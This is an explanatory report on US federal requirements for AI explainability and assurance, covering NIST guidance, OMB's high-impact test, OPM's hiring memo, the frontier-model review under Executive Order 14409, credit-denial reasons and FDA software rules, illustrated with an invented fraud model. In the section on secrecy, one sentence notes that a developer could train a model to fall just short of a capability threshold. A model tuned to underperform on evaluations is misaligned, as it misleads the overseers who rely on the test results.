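# Explainability and assurance requirements for AI in United States federal policy, and the technical standards behind them

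## What explainability and assurance mean in United States federal policy

United States federal policy calls for explainability and assurance in artificial intelligence (AI). Explainability is the ability of a system, or of tools applied to it, to give reasons for its outputs that a particular audience can use. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that a system has the properties its owner claims. The policy is spread across statutes, executive orders, memoranda and voluntary guidelines, and much of the technical detail comes from standards that private bodies write. Officials who have to require that a system be explainable, or sign a statement that it is, need to know what the terms mean in these documents and which documents are still binding.

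Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a model's workings or the meaning of its output, and sources disagree about where it ends and explainability begins. Transparency means telling people that a system exists, what it is for, what data went into it and who is responsible for it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, distinguishes the three terms in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. There, transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the result means to the user. These distinctions are harder to maintain in practice. Someone who asks why she was sent a file usually wants to know both how and why the system made that decision, and many researchers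 use "interpretable" only for a model simple enough to understand without added tools.

### An invented fraud model

A hypothetical federal benefits agency uses a model to score every incoming claim for likely fraud and sends the high-scoring claims to human investigators. Suppose 200,000 of the claims it scores each year are legitimate. Each percentage point of error on those claims would send 2,000 of them to fraud investigators every year.

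Suppose the agency has tested the model well. Its staff ran the model on several years of closed cases, counted the honest claims it flagged and the frauds it missed, compared the counts across regions and age groups, and repeated the tests after launch. NIST calls such work testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The agency now has good evidence of how often the model errs, which gives it assurance about the model's accuracy, but it has no explanation of any single result. The model combines several hundred inputs and returns only a number for each claim, such as 0.91, so the claimant cannot tell which fact to dispute and the investigator doesn't know where to start.

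Suppose a one-page scorecard replaces the model. A claim gets points for a bank account changed in the past month, a new address, or an employer missing from the state register, and claims that score above a threshold go to investigators. Anyone can read the scorecard, and its explanation of each flag is complete and accurate. The system is still unsafe, because it also flags people who have just fled a violent home or lost their home to a flood, and nobody has run it on past cases to find out how many.

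Publishing more information would not fix either version. If the agency listed its model in a public inventory, with its purpose and data sources, the claimant would know that a model had scored her but not why. A plausible but wrong explanation would be worse, such as a letter that cites her new address when her ZIP code drove the score. That explanation lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually drove the model's output.

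These properties support each other. A reviewer reading the scorecard might spot the flood problem before anyone ran a test, and a test can expose a false explanation. But neither can replace the other, and if the author of a requirement writes "explainable" but means "safe", the result may well be the one-page scorecard.

Four people want something from the invented model:

- The claimant wants a reason in plain language that she can compare with her own records and dispute. The model's overall error rate is no use to her, least of all if she is one of the errors.
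- The investigator wants to know which part of the file to open first and how far to trust the score. Too persuasive a list of reasons could lead him to see fraud in an ordinary file.
- The official who accepts the risk, whose signature puts the model into use, wants to know how often it errs, who bears the errors and what would make her switch it off.
- The outside auditor wants records (which version ran, on what data, who tested it and how) good enough to repeat the work and perhaps disagree with it.

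The claimant and the investigator mostly need explanations, while the official and the auditor mostly need assurance. These needs overlap, because an auditor without an explanation of how the model works will struggle to judge whether the tests covered the right cases.

### Who writes the rules

Congress provides the legal basis for federal AI policy. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, and later orders use that definition. The AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 deal with agencies' own use of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. It found 94 current requirements that apply government-wide, and ten executive branch groups that oversee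 or advise on AI.

Agencies may not meet all the requirements that apply to them. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on carrying out their existing AI requirements. By July 2025, three agencies had implemented a total of four. GAO also published an accountability framework in 2021 with questions and procedures for auditors. The invented model's outside auditor would use this kind of document.

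The president directs executive agencies by executive order. An order needs no vote in Congress, and a successor can revoke it on taking office. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, issues memoranda that tell agencies how to carry out orders and statutes. Some of these memoranda cover the AI that agencies use or buy. Another, M-21-06 of November 2020, covers how agencies regulate AI in the private sector. The memoranda on agency use matter most for the invented fraud model, because a federal agency runs it on its own claims.

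Sector regulators apply their own statutes to AI in their fields, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices and the banking agencies do with lending models. Their rules can bind private companies directly, whereas an OMB memorandum affects a company only through the terms agencies put in their contracts.

NIST does research, builds tests and writes guidelines, but it does not regulate. Agencies and companies must follow its work only when a law, an order or a contract requires it. NIST also does not write most technical standards. In the United States, according to NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), the private sector largely develops voluntary consensus standards, which come out of an open process and have no legal force of their own. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE are two of the bodies that publish them.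 Federal agencies contribute requirements and technical expertise, then cite the finished standards in regulations and purchases. NIST has recently begun drafting text for such bodies to take up.

NIST also has a small center that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

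The center's leadership has been no steadier. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet TechNews. In October Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cybersecurity chiefs. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), from November 8, described a body with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. Sixteen days later the center published a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and opened it for comment until February 22. That answers part of the complaint, although a guide to evaluating models is not the same as evaluation results. The concern about independence remains, because assurance depends on evidence that outsiders have reason to believe,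 and they may have less reason to believe a tester whose staff report to the White House.

### How the federal wording developed

Most of the wording on explanation and assurance comes from the documents below.

| Date | Document | Relevant wording | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | NIST's standards plan | Lists explainability among the subjects of "trustworthiness" standards, beside accuracy, safety and security | Advisory |
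| December 2020 | Executive Order 13960 | Agencies' AI should be "understandable" and "traceable", among other principles | Among the orders GAO treated as current in 2025 |
| January 2023 | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | "Explainable and interpretable" is one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | More than 100 requirements for agencies on safe and responsible AI | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
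| April 2025 | OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Seven minimum risk management practices for "high-impact" AI | Replaced the Biden-era memorandum M-24-10 |

The 2019 plan is more candid than much of what followed. In it, NIST acknowledged that the ability to understand AI systems' decisions and measure their trustworthiness was limited. NIST also warned that a standard can hold back the technology it was meant to help if it comes before anyone understands that technology well enough.

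Executive Order 13960 turned the aspiration into an instruction to agencies but left them considerable discretion. The operations and outcomes of an agency's AI must be "sufficiently understandable by subject matter experts, users, and others, as appropriate". The order lets the agency decide what is sufficient and who counts as "others", and an agency could satisfy "subject matter experts" with a report too technical for benefit claimants. Under the traceability principle, the agency should document a system's design and use, along with relevant inputs and outputs, "to the extent practicable". For the invented model, the agency would need to be able to reconstruct, a year later, which version scored a given claim and on what data. Understandability is close to explainability, and traceability provides some of the evidence needed for assurance.

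NIST's framework gives more detail on what the terms require. It divides the work into four functions. The invented agency would decide who is accountable for the fraud model (govern), set out what the model is for and whom it could hurt (map), test it (measure), and act on the results, perhaps by raising the score at which a claim goes to an investigator (manage). The framework advises explaining a system in a way that fits the reader's role, knowledge and skill, a point NIST had developed in its 2021 paper on four principles of explanation. It also warns that the characteristics can conflict, for instance when making a system more interpretable reduces privacy.

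The 2023 order lasted fifteen months. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarizes it as a direction to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure while protecting privacy and addressing algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, and three days later signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a new AI action plan and revisions to the OMB memoranda then in force. OMB issued M-25-21 that April, along with M-25-22, a companion memorandum on buying AI.

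NIST's framework outlived the 2023 order because it did not depend on the order. Congress had asked for such a framework in the 2020 Act, and NIST published it nine months before President Biden signed the order. The July 2025 action plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, but not its references to explainability.

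Between 2020 and 2025, the emphasis of federal policy moved from a principle to a set of procedures. Executive Order 13960, issued in 2020, required agencies' AI to be understandable. M-25-21, issued in 2025, requires practices such as testing before deployment, monitoring afterwards and offering a route of appeal, but none of its seven practices has explanation in its title. Agencies still need explanations because it is hard to run a fair appeal without giving reasons, but the 2020 order and NIST's framework call for them more explicitly.

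More recent executive orders have mostly addressed other topics. A July 2025 order deals with truthfulness and ideological neutrality in the models that agencies buy. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is about security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs agencies to harden federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security.

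### "Super Intelligence" in current documents

President Trump's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), signed on September 29, 2026, directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents.

The order changes only the name. Its definition of superintelligence, quoted in Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, refers to the existing statutory definition of AI in section 9401(3), which covers any machine-based system that can pursue human-defined objectives by making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". In a federal memorandum, the term therefore now includes the invented agency's fraud model, and also the one-page scorecard if a computer adds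 up the points. This is broader than the technology industry's usual meaning, a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds.

In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey explains to privacy and governance professionals that existing regulations and contracts can stay as they are. The State Department likewise left legal language and historical records alone when it extended the new term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*.

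Federal websites now use both "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which keeps its original publication date, has the new title, but its menu still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". Giella found both terms on other agencies' websites. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicts that Congress will do the same. A search of federal material for only one of the terms will therefore miss some of it.

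Someone drafting a requirement is probably safest citing section 9401(3) itself, which fixes the scope whichever name the document uses. Even this approach may stop working if the statute changes. Dickey notes that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislative language on a federal definition of "super intelligence" and on possible changes to existing statutory references to AI. The 60 days ended on November 28, 2026, and any such change would need a vote in Congress.

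## Deciding which AI systems a requirement covers

The statutory definition of AI covers almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations, so a requirement that applied to all of it would subject a spam filter to the same checks as a fraud model. Whoever writes a requirement therefore has to choose which systems it covers. They can choose by use, based on what decision a system informs and whom that decision could hurt, or by capability, based on what a model could do regardless of who uses it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes this choice as central to the debate over frontier AI and proposes regulating large AI developers as companies as an alternative to both. Federal policy currently selects agencies' own AI by use and frontier models by capability.

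### The high-impact test

OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually cited as M-25-21, sets the rules for agencies' own AI. It covers AI that federal agencies, including independent regulators, develop, use or buy. It does not cover private companies' own AI, and it generally does not apply to state governments, although states run unemployment insurance and food assistance. It would probably not cover a state's copy of the invented fraud model.

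A system must also count as AI. OMB takes its definition from section 238(g) of the 2019 defense authorization act instead of section 9401(3), and adds its own guidance. No system is too simple to count, but OMB excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Whether the one-page scorecard counts therefore depends on how its points were chosen. If staff fitted the points to past cases by a statistical method, the scorecard is probably AI. If a committee chose them by judgment, it isn't, and the agency doesn't have to apply any of the memorandum's safeguards, even though the scorecard flags the same flood victims.

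AI is high-impact if an agency relies on its output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and if the effect of that decision or action is legal, material, binding or significant for any of six interests:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
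- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

Any one of the four kinds of effect is enough, so a decision need not be final or legally binding. "Principal basis" is harder to interpret because OMB does not define it. The wording is "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis," so an AI score can qualify even if the decision also relies on a caseworker's notes. But OMB notes in footnote 27 that AI can be part of a decision process in a sensitive field without being a principal basis for the result. Agencies have considerable discretion over cases that fall between these two.

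OMB limits that discretion with a list of fifteen categories it presumes to be high-impact. Five concern physical danger: critical infrastructure, robots and vehicles, attack and active defense, hazardous chemicals and biological agents, and the design of equipment or public works that could fail dangerously. Six concern decisions about people, in health care, law enforcement, immigration, public biometric identification, government benefits and federal employment. The other four cover access to government facilities, enforcement of sanctions and export controls, limits on protected speech, and translation that is legally binding or feeds directly into an agency decision. The presumption is a little circular because it applies only to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for an agency decision or action, which is half of what the agency has to determine.

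An agency can rebut the presumption in writing, without approval from anyone outside the agency. An official documents why the use does not meet the definition and notifies the chief AI officer, whom every agency must appoint. That officer can reverse the determination at any time and must give it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary of the determination and the reasons for it, as far as law and policy allow.

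OMB says a high-impact determination "is possible whether there is or is not human oversight". An agency that wants to rebut the presumption has to show what the person in the loop does with the output.

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it and tracks it centrally, people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out "when possible", and the agency still applies the minimum practices where practicable. OMB does not say how small or short a pilot must be to count as limited.

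### Applying the test to the invented fraud model

The hypothetical benefits agency's model only refers claims to investigators, who decide what happens next. Because OMB's benefits category expressly includes detecting fraudulent use of government services, the agency would have to write a rebuttal if it wanted to argue that the model decides nothing.

Whether a score is a principal basis for a decision depends on which decision is examined. Suppose a model scores a claim and refers it to an investigator, who obtains bank records, calls the employer and denies the claim because of what she finds. The agency has a fair case that the score was not a principal basis for the denial, because it only started the inquiry. But the referral is also an action, and the score is its only basis, since nobody reads the file before the model sends it on.

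The remaining question is whether a referral has a material or significant effect on access to benefits. If the agency withholds payment for six weeks while it investigates, the referral has such an effect on a claimant with rent due, even if the investigator clears her. The model is then high-impact, and a rebuttal that discussed only the final denial would leave out the effect of the delay. If the agency keeps paying during the investigation and makes no other demand on the claimant, the case for exemption is much stronger, although the search of her bank records still affects her privacy. The agency could therefore change the model's status by continuing payments during investigations, which would also remove much of the harm.

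The pilot exemption is poorly suited to fraud detection because people who file fraudulent claims would be the most likely to opt out. The agency could instead score claims in the background for three months without sending the scores to investigators, then compare the results with what its ordinary process found.

### How agencies have classified their uses

Agencies list their AI uses in annual public inventories. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, or 12.3% of the total. In 2024, under the Biden administration's test, agencies classed 351 uses as rights- or safety-impacting, or 16.5%. That test applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which seems easier to meet than the current test's "principal basis". The number of flagged uses still rose, but their share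 fell because the whole inventory grew by 69%, to more than 3,600 uses.

Another figure for 2024 is 227 flagged uses out of roughly 1,700, from the combined inventory the government first released that December. Brookings' percentages imply a total of about 2,130, so its figure of 351 probably comes from a later, fuller version. Measured against the December release instead, the flagged share fell only slightly, from about 13% to 12.3%.

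Brookings also matched more than 1,000 individual uses across the two years, by agency and name, to see which had changed status. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 (about 85%) kept a high-impact label. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, one of which is machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. They newly labeled eight uses high-impact, some of them in health care billing and diagnosis.

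These downgrades explain only part of the fall in the flagged share. Restoring all 32 would raise the 2025 figure to about 13.2%, still well short of 16.5%. The rest must come from uses that are new, renamed or retired, and the inventories don't show how many of the new ones are harmless office tools and how many would have met the older test. The inventories are also self-reported, and many entries lack an identifier for tracking them from year to year.

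The reasons for the downgrades are more worrying than their number. In more than half of the cases, the agency reasoned that the AI was not, in Brookings's wording, "the principal basis" for a decision. The wording in M-25-21 is "a principal basis". If agencies are applying the stricter wording, they are exempting systems that the memorandum covers, including any system whose output counts as much as a human's judgment. Even a correct label doesn't guarantee the safeguards, since more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about those safeguards.

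### OPM's reading of "principal basis"

The most detailed official reading of the phrase came in August 2026 from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy. In OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), the agency advised departments that four kinds of use are generally not high-impact:

- drafting job announcements, qualification requirements and interview questions
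- supporting the evaluation of applicants, including résumé screening
- checking files for missing documents before a final offer
- analyzing completed hiring in aggregate

OPM consulted OMB but reached its own conclusions. Each agency must still make and document its own determination, and M-25-21 prevails if OPM's memorandum conflicts with it.

Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so OPM needed a reason to exempt it. OPM's reason depends on what justifies the decision. If an official reviews the underlying record, checks the reasoning and would reach the same result from the source documents, the record and the official's judgment justify the decision, not the AI's summary. If officials in practice approve whatever the AI produces, its output is a principal basis for the decision and the use is high-impact, even if a review step exists on paper.

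OPM extends this reasoning to AI that scores and ranks candidates, so long as an official can trace each score to the agency's adopted scoring plan and the applicant's own responses. If nobody can review how the system arrived at a score, OPM considers the score likely to be a principal basis even if an official certifies it. Explainability therefore affects whether a requirement covers a system. By this logic, the invented fraud model, which returns only 0.91, would be harder to exempt than a model whose scores an official can retrace. This also creates a perverse incentive, because an agency could attach plausible but unfaithful explanations to its scores and cite them as evidence that its officials review the results independently.

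Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed OPM's clearer instructions but objected to how it decided which tools are high-impact. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries argued that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without being labeled high-impact. The "most striking example" was applicant evaluation, where summaries of candidates and recommendations about them will probably influence the hiring decision, yet under OPM's reading the agency need not apply the minimum practices. Anex-Ries added that agencies can still use a tool labeled high-impact, as long as they apply safeguards. OPM makes the same point in its memo, which somewhat weakens the case for avoiding the label.

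OPM argues that agencies had been too cautious. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, its chief information officer, Starr, explains that a human resources employee who tries AI risks being accused of misuse, while others benefit from faster hiring. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Starr gives the example of checking minimum qualifications, where the job requirements and the résumé determine the outcome. AI that highlights the relevant lines supports the decision without becoming its basis, provided the official considers the whole application package.

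The argument depends mostly on that proviso. Congress used a similar condition for medical software, where part of the test is whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. But an official with 300 applications and a highlighted summary of each may well read the summaries and skim the rest, which would hurt applicants whose relevant experience the AI failed to highlight. OPM anticipates this by asking for sampling and quality checks, especially on determinations that would remove someone from consideration. However, the agency that benefits from the exemption also writes the record that supports it. OPM's reading of M-25-21 is defensible, but an agency relying on it should have better evidence than a signature. For instance, it could plant errors in some AI summaries and count how many its officials catch.

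An exemption from the high-impact rules leaves other duties in place. Agencies must still verify that AI-assisted hiring applies veterans' preference correctly, accommodates disabled applicants, protects all applicants' data, leaves an auditable record and preserves any existing way to request reconsideration.

### Capability and Executive Order 14409

M-25-21 does not apply to a model that no agency uses, however dangerous it is. President Trump addressed some of those models in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified benchmarking process to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles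 electronic intelligence and defends classified networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality and security, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get early access to the model. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

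Accounts of the order often get two details wrong. The 30-day period precedes a developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", which may come well before any public release. The order uses "classified" to describe the benchmarking process and does not separately classify the threshold, though The Next Web reports that the threshold is classified in practice.

The White House finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but declined to publish it, though it is not classified. The order does not require publication (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), and the framework was still unpublished on October 13 (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Public knowledge of it comes mainly from unnamed people who attended meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026), the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art"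 capabilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. It does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, developers would have to limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

In a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September 9, sources said the White House had not let companies at the meeting scan or photograph the document. One source said the definition amounted to assuming that developers know a frontier model when they are making one. The sources also found no process for publicly reporting incidents.

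### Secrecy and the voluntary review

The administration has offered little public argument for keeping the framework private, but there is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A benchmark for hacking ability could show adversaries which attacks American agencies fear most. A developer who knew the tasks could also train a model to fall just short of the threshold. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that pre-release review is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified.

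De Mooy objects that none of this requires a secret threshold. For decades, the government has published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures used in export controls so that companies can work out their obligations, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. A developer should likewise be able to predict, before training ends, whether its model will face review. This seems right, and the case for publishing the rest of the framework is stronger, because rules on how to request a review, how long it lasts and who may become a trusted partner would reveal little about hacking.

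Secrecy also affects competition. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the August meeting, along with some smaller companies. Firms that weren't invited had to guess what the framework contained. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the covered models, the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from left and right wanted the text published.

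Under the order, the NSA director both oversees the standard and decides which models meet it, which is a further problem for assurance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Their staff already work in secure facilities and they take no money from the developers, so they could give a second opinion without declassifying the benchmark, though this would add time and cost.

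There is still dispute over how voluntary the review is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that on June 12, while agencies were drafting the framework, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it waited for approval before a broad release in July. The think tank, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a developer deciding whether to take part would reasonably notice that the government had just used a different legal power to shut down a competitor's models.

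### What a capability threshold misses

The order's criteria cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. If Axios' sources are right, the framework also leaves out open models, which a developer cannot recall once people have downloaded them. The Congressional Research Service adds that coverage could fail if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

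Drafters have often used the amount of computing used in training as a simpler threshold. The earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Developers can measure this figure and predict it before training starts. De Mooy considers such a threshold a useful screen but a poor definition of risk, because more efficient methods can produce the same ability with less computing, and cheap additional training can change what a finished model can do. A threshold for single models also doesn't account for several agents that share tools and data and together do what none could do alone.

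A capability threshold also misses ordinary systems used in sensitive settings. The hypothetical fraud model falls far below the NSA's threshold, but its errors send honest claimants to investigators. If the agency rebuilt the system on a frontier model that had been through the review, the agency would gain little assurance about the fraud scores, because the government would have tested the frontier model's ability to hack.

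### National security systems

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system. The statutory definition of such a system includes those used for intelligence work, military command, weapons and other functions critical to military or intelligence missions, as well as systems that agencies always protect as classified. Routine administrative systems do not qualify merely because they support a mission, so M-25-21 would normally cover a Defense Department model that screens travel claims for fraud.

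Intelligence agencies have a wider exemption. OMB encourages but does not require them to follow the minimum practices, even for AI outside national security systems. The Defense Department must follow the practices for the AI that M-25-21 covers, but it does not have to inventory individual uses. The public counts of high-impact AI therefore leave out much of the military's use.

For the excluded systems, OMB refers agencies to the Defense Department's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence community's AI ethics principles and Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of that directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

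President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 on June 5, 2026, three days after the executive order. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff and to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operates within the law and government policy. Those four terms require assurance about how a system behaves, but they do not require the system to give reasons. An official who buys one model for both a personnel office and a military command system will therefore have to follow two sets of rules, and should record which parts of the deployment fall under each.

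## Deciding who is owed an explanation and what it must say

An agency whose system falls under a requirement still has to decide who gets an explanation, what it contains and when it arrives. No general federal statute specifies this for AI. Some older laws entitle particular people, such as refused borrowers and people who lose benefits, to reasons. Another exempts medical software from regulation if it shows clinicians the basis for its advice. These laws set different standards for explanations, and NIST's account of a good explanation is useful for comparing them.

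### NIST's four principles

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a non-binding NIST research report, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) proposed four principles for systems that have to be explainable. They accept that some AI systems need no explanation.

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output, or for the process behind it.
- Meaningful: the intended reader can understand the explanation.
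- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output. This is close to faithfulness.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle is very easy to meet. If the hypothetical benefits agency wrote to a claimant that its fraud model had "found irregular patterns", the letter would meet it by giving a reason of sorts, but she could do nothing with that reason. A letter that clearly named the wrong fact would be meaningful but inaccurate.

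The accuracy of an explanation is separate from the accuracy of the decision. A model can wrongly flag an honest claimant, and the explanation can still identify the true reason, which is that her employer was missing from the state register. She needs that explanation to correct the mistake.

A system can reach its knowledge limits in two ways, which Phillips and colleagues illustrate with software that identifies birds. Someone may give it a picture of an apple, which is outside its subject, or a picture of a bird too blurred to identify. In both cases the software should report that it can't identify the picture instead of naming a species. The fraud model would have the same problem with a claimant from a state that doesn't share its employer register. It should return the claim unscored, because treating the absent record as a missing employer would make the claimant look suspicious.

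The principles of meaning and accuracy can conflict. Phillips and colleagues explain that a detailed account may be correct but useless to most readers, while a short, clear one may omit much of what the system did. They give the example of a tornado warning, which justifiably omits the forecasters' reasons for issuing it because people need to take shelter.

Because the fraud model uses several hundred inputs, it is hard to write an explanation that is both readable and complete. Suppose three inputs account for 40% of what pushed a claim over the threshold, and 200 others account for the rest. A letter naming only the three would be readable but would leave out 60% of the explanation, while few people would read a letter naming all 203. A requirement can reasonably allow the shorter letter, provided that the three reasons are true and contributed the most. It should not allow the agency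 to replace an awkward reason with a more presentable one.

### Reasons for a refused loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has for decades entitled a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which carries out the act, a creditor generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A notice of refusal must either include the reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The act also covers government lenders, so it can apply to a federal agency that makes farm loans, but not to one that pays benefits.

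The creditor must give specific reasons, and they must be the principal ones for its decision. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so a creditor could not give "your score was 0.91" as the reason. The official commentary adds that a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must describe factors the creditor actually considered, and the creditor can't omit a principal reason because the applicant might not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

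This settles the conflict between meaning and accuracy quite well, because the list is short but everything on it has to be true and important. But it gives the applicant less than she might want. The creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" can be enough. It also doesn't have to say what would change the result, or how reliable the model is for people like her.

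The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that creditors still owe specific reasons even when their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. A creditor that can't work out why its model refused someone therefore can't lawfully rely on the model for that refusal.

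The next circular, CFPB (2023), addressed the checklist of common reasons in the Bureau's sample forms. Creditors could not rely on the checklist if it did not accurately and specifically describe their actual reasons. For example, if a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, ticking "insufficient income" would probably not meet this requirement. DS News, a mortgage trade outlet, noted that the checklist was not exhaustive.

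The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the Bureau's general grounds were that nobody was entitled to rely on guidance that went beyond a statute or regulation, and that even lawful guidance should be reinstated only if it was needed to reduce compliance burdens.

The withdrawal removed the Bureau's interpretation but not the legal duty, because withdrawing a circular can't amend a statute or a regulation. The 2022 answer follows from the text of the act, which has no exception for complicated models. Regulation B also supports the 2023 answer, since its appendix on sample forms warns creditors against ticking the closest listed reason when it isn't the one they used. Anyone drafting a requirement should cite the act and section 1002.9 of title 12 of the Code of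 Federal Regulations, and use the circulars only as background.

### Advice that a clinician can check

Medical software law uses explanation differently. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet all four of these criteria:

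1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

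Software that fails one of the other criteria remains a device, however clearly it explains its findings. This includes programs that read X-rays and programs that advise patients directly.

FDA published new guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29. It replaced a 2022 version that had drawn criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary. In the current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency recommends that developers give clinicians four kinds of information for the independent review:

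- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, with instructions on how to obtain it and how good the data must be
- a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, and anything unknown, such as missing or unexpected data

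These are recommendations, and a developer can use another approach if it allows independent review. FDA also warns against overloading the clinician with information. It suggests presenting what is most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available, which is another way to make an explanation both meaningful and accurate.

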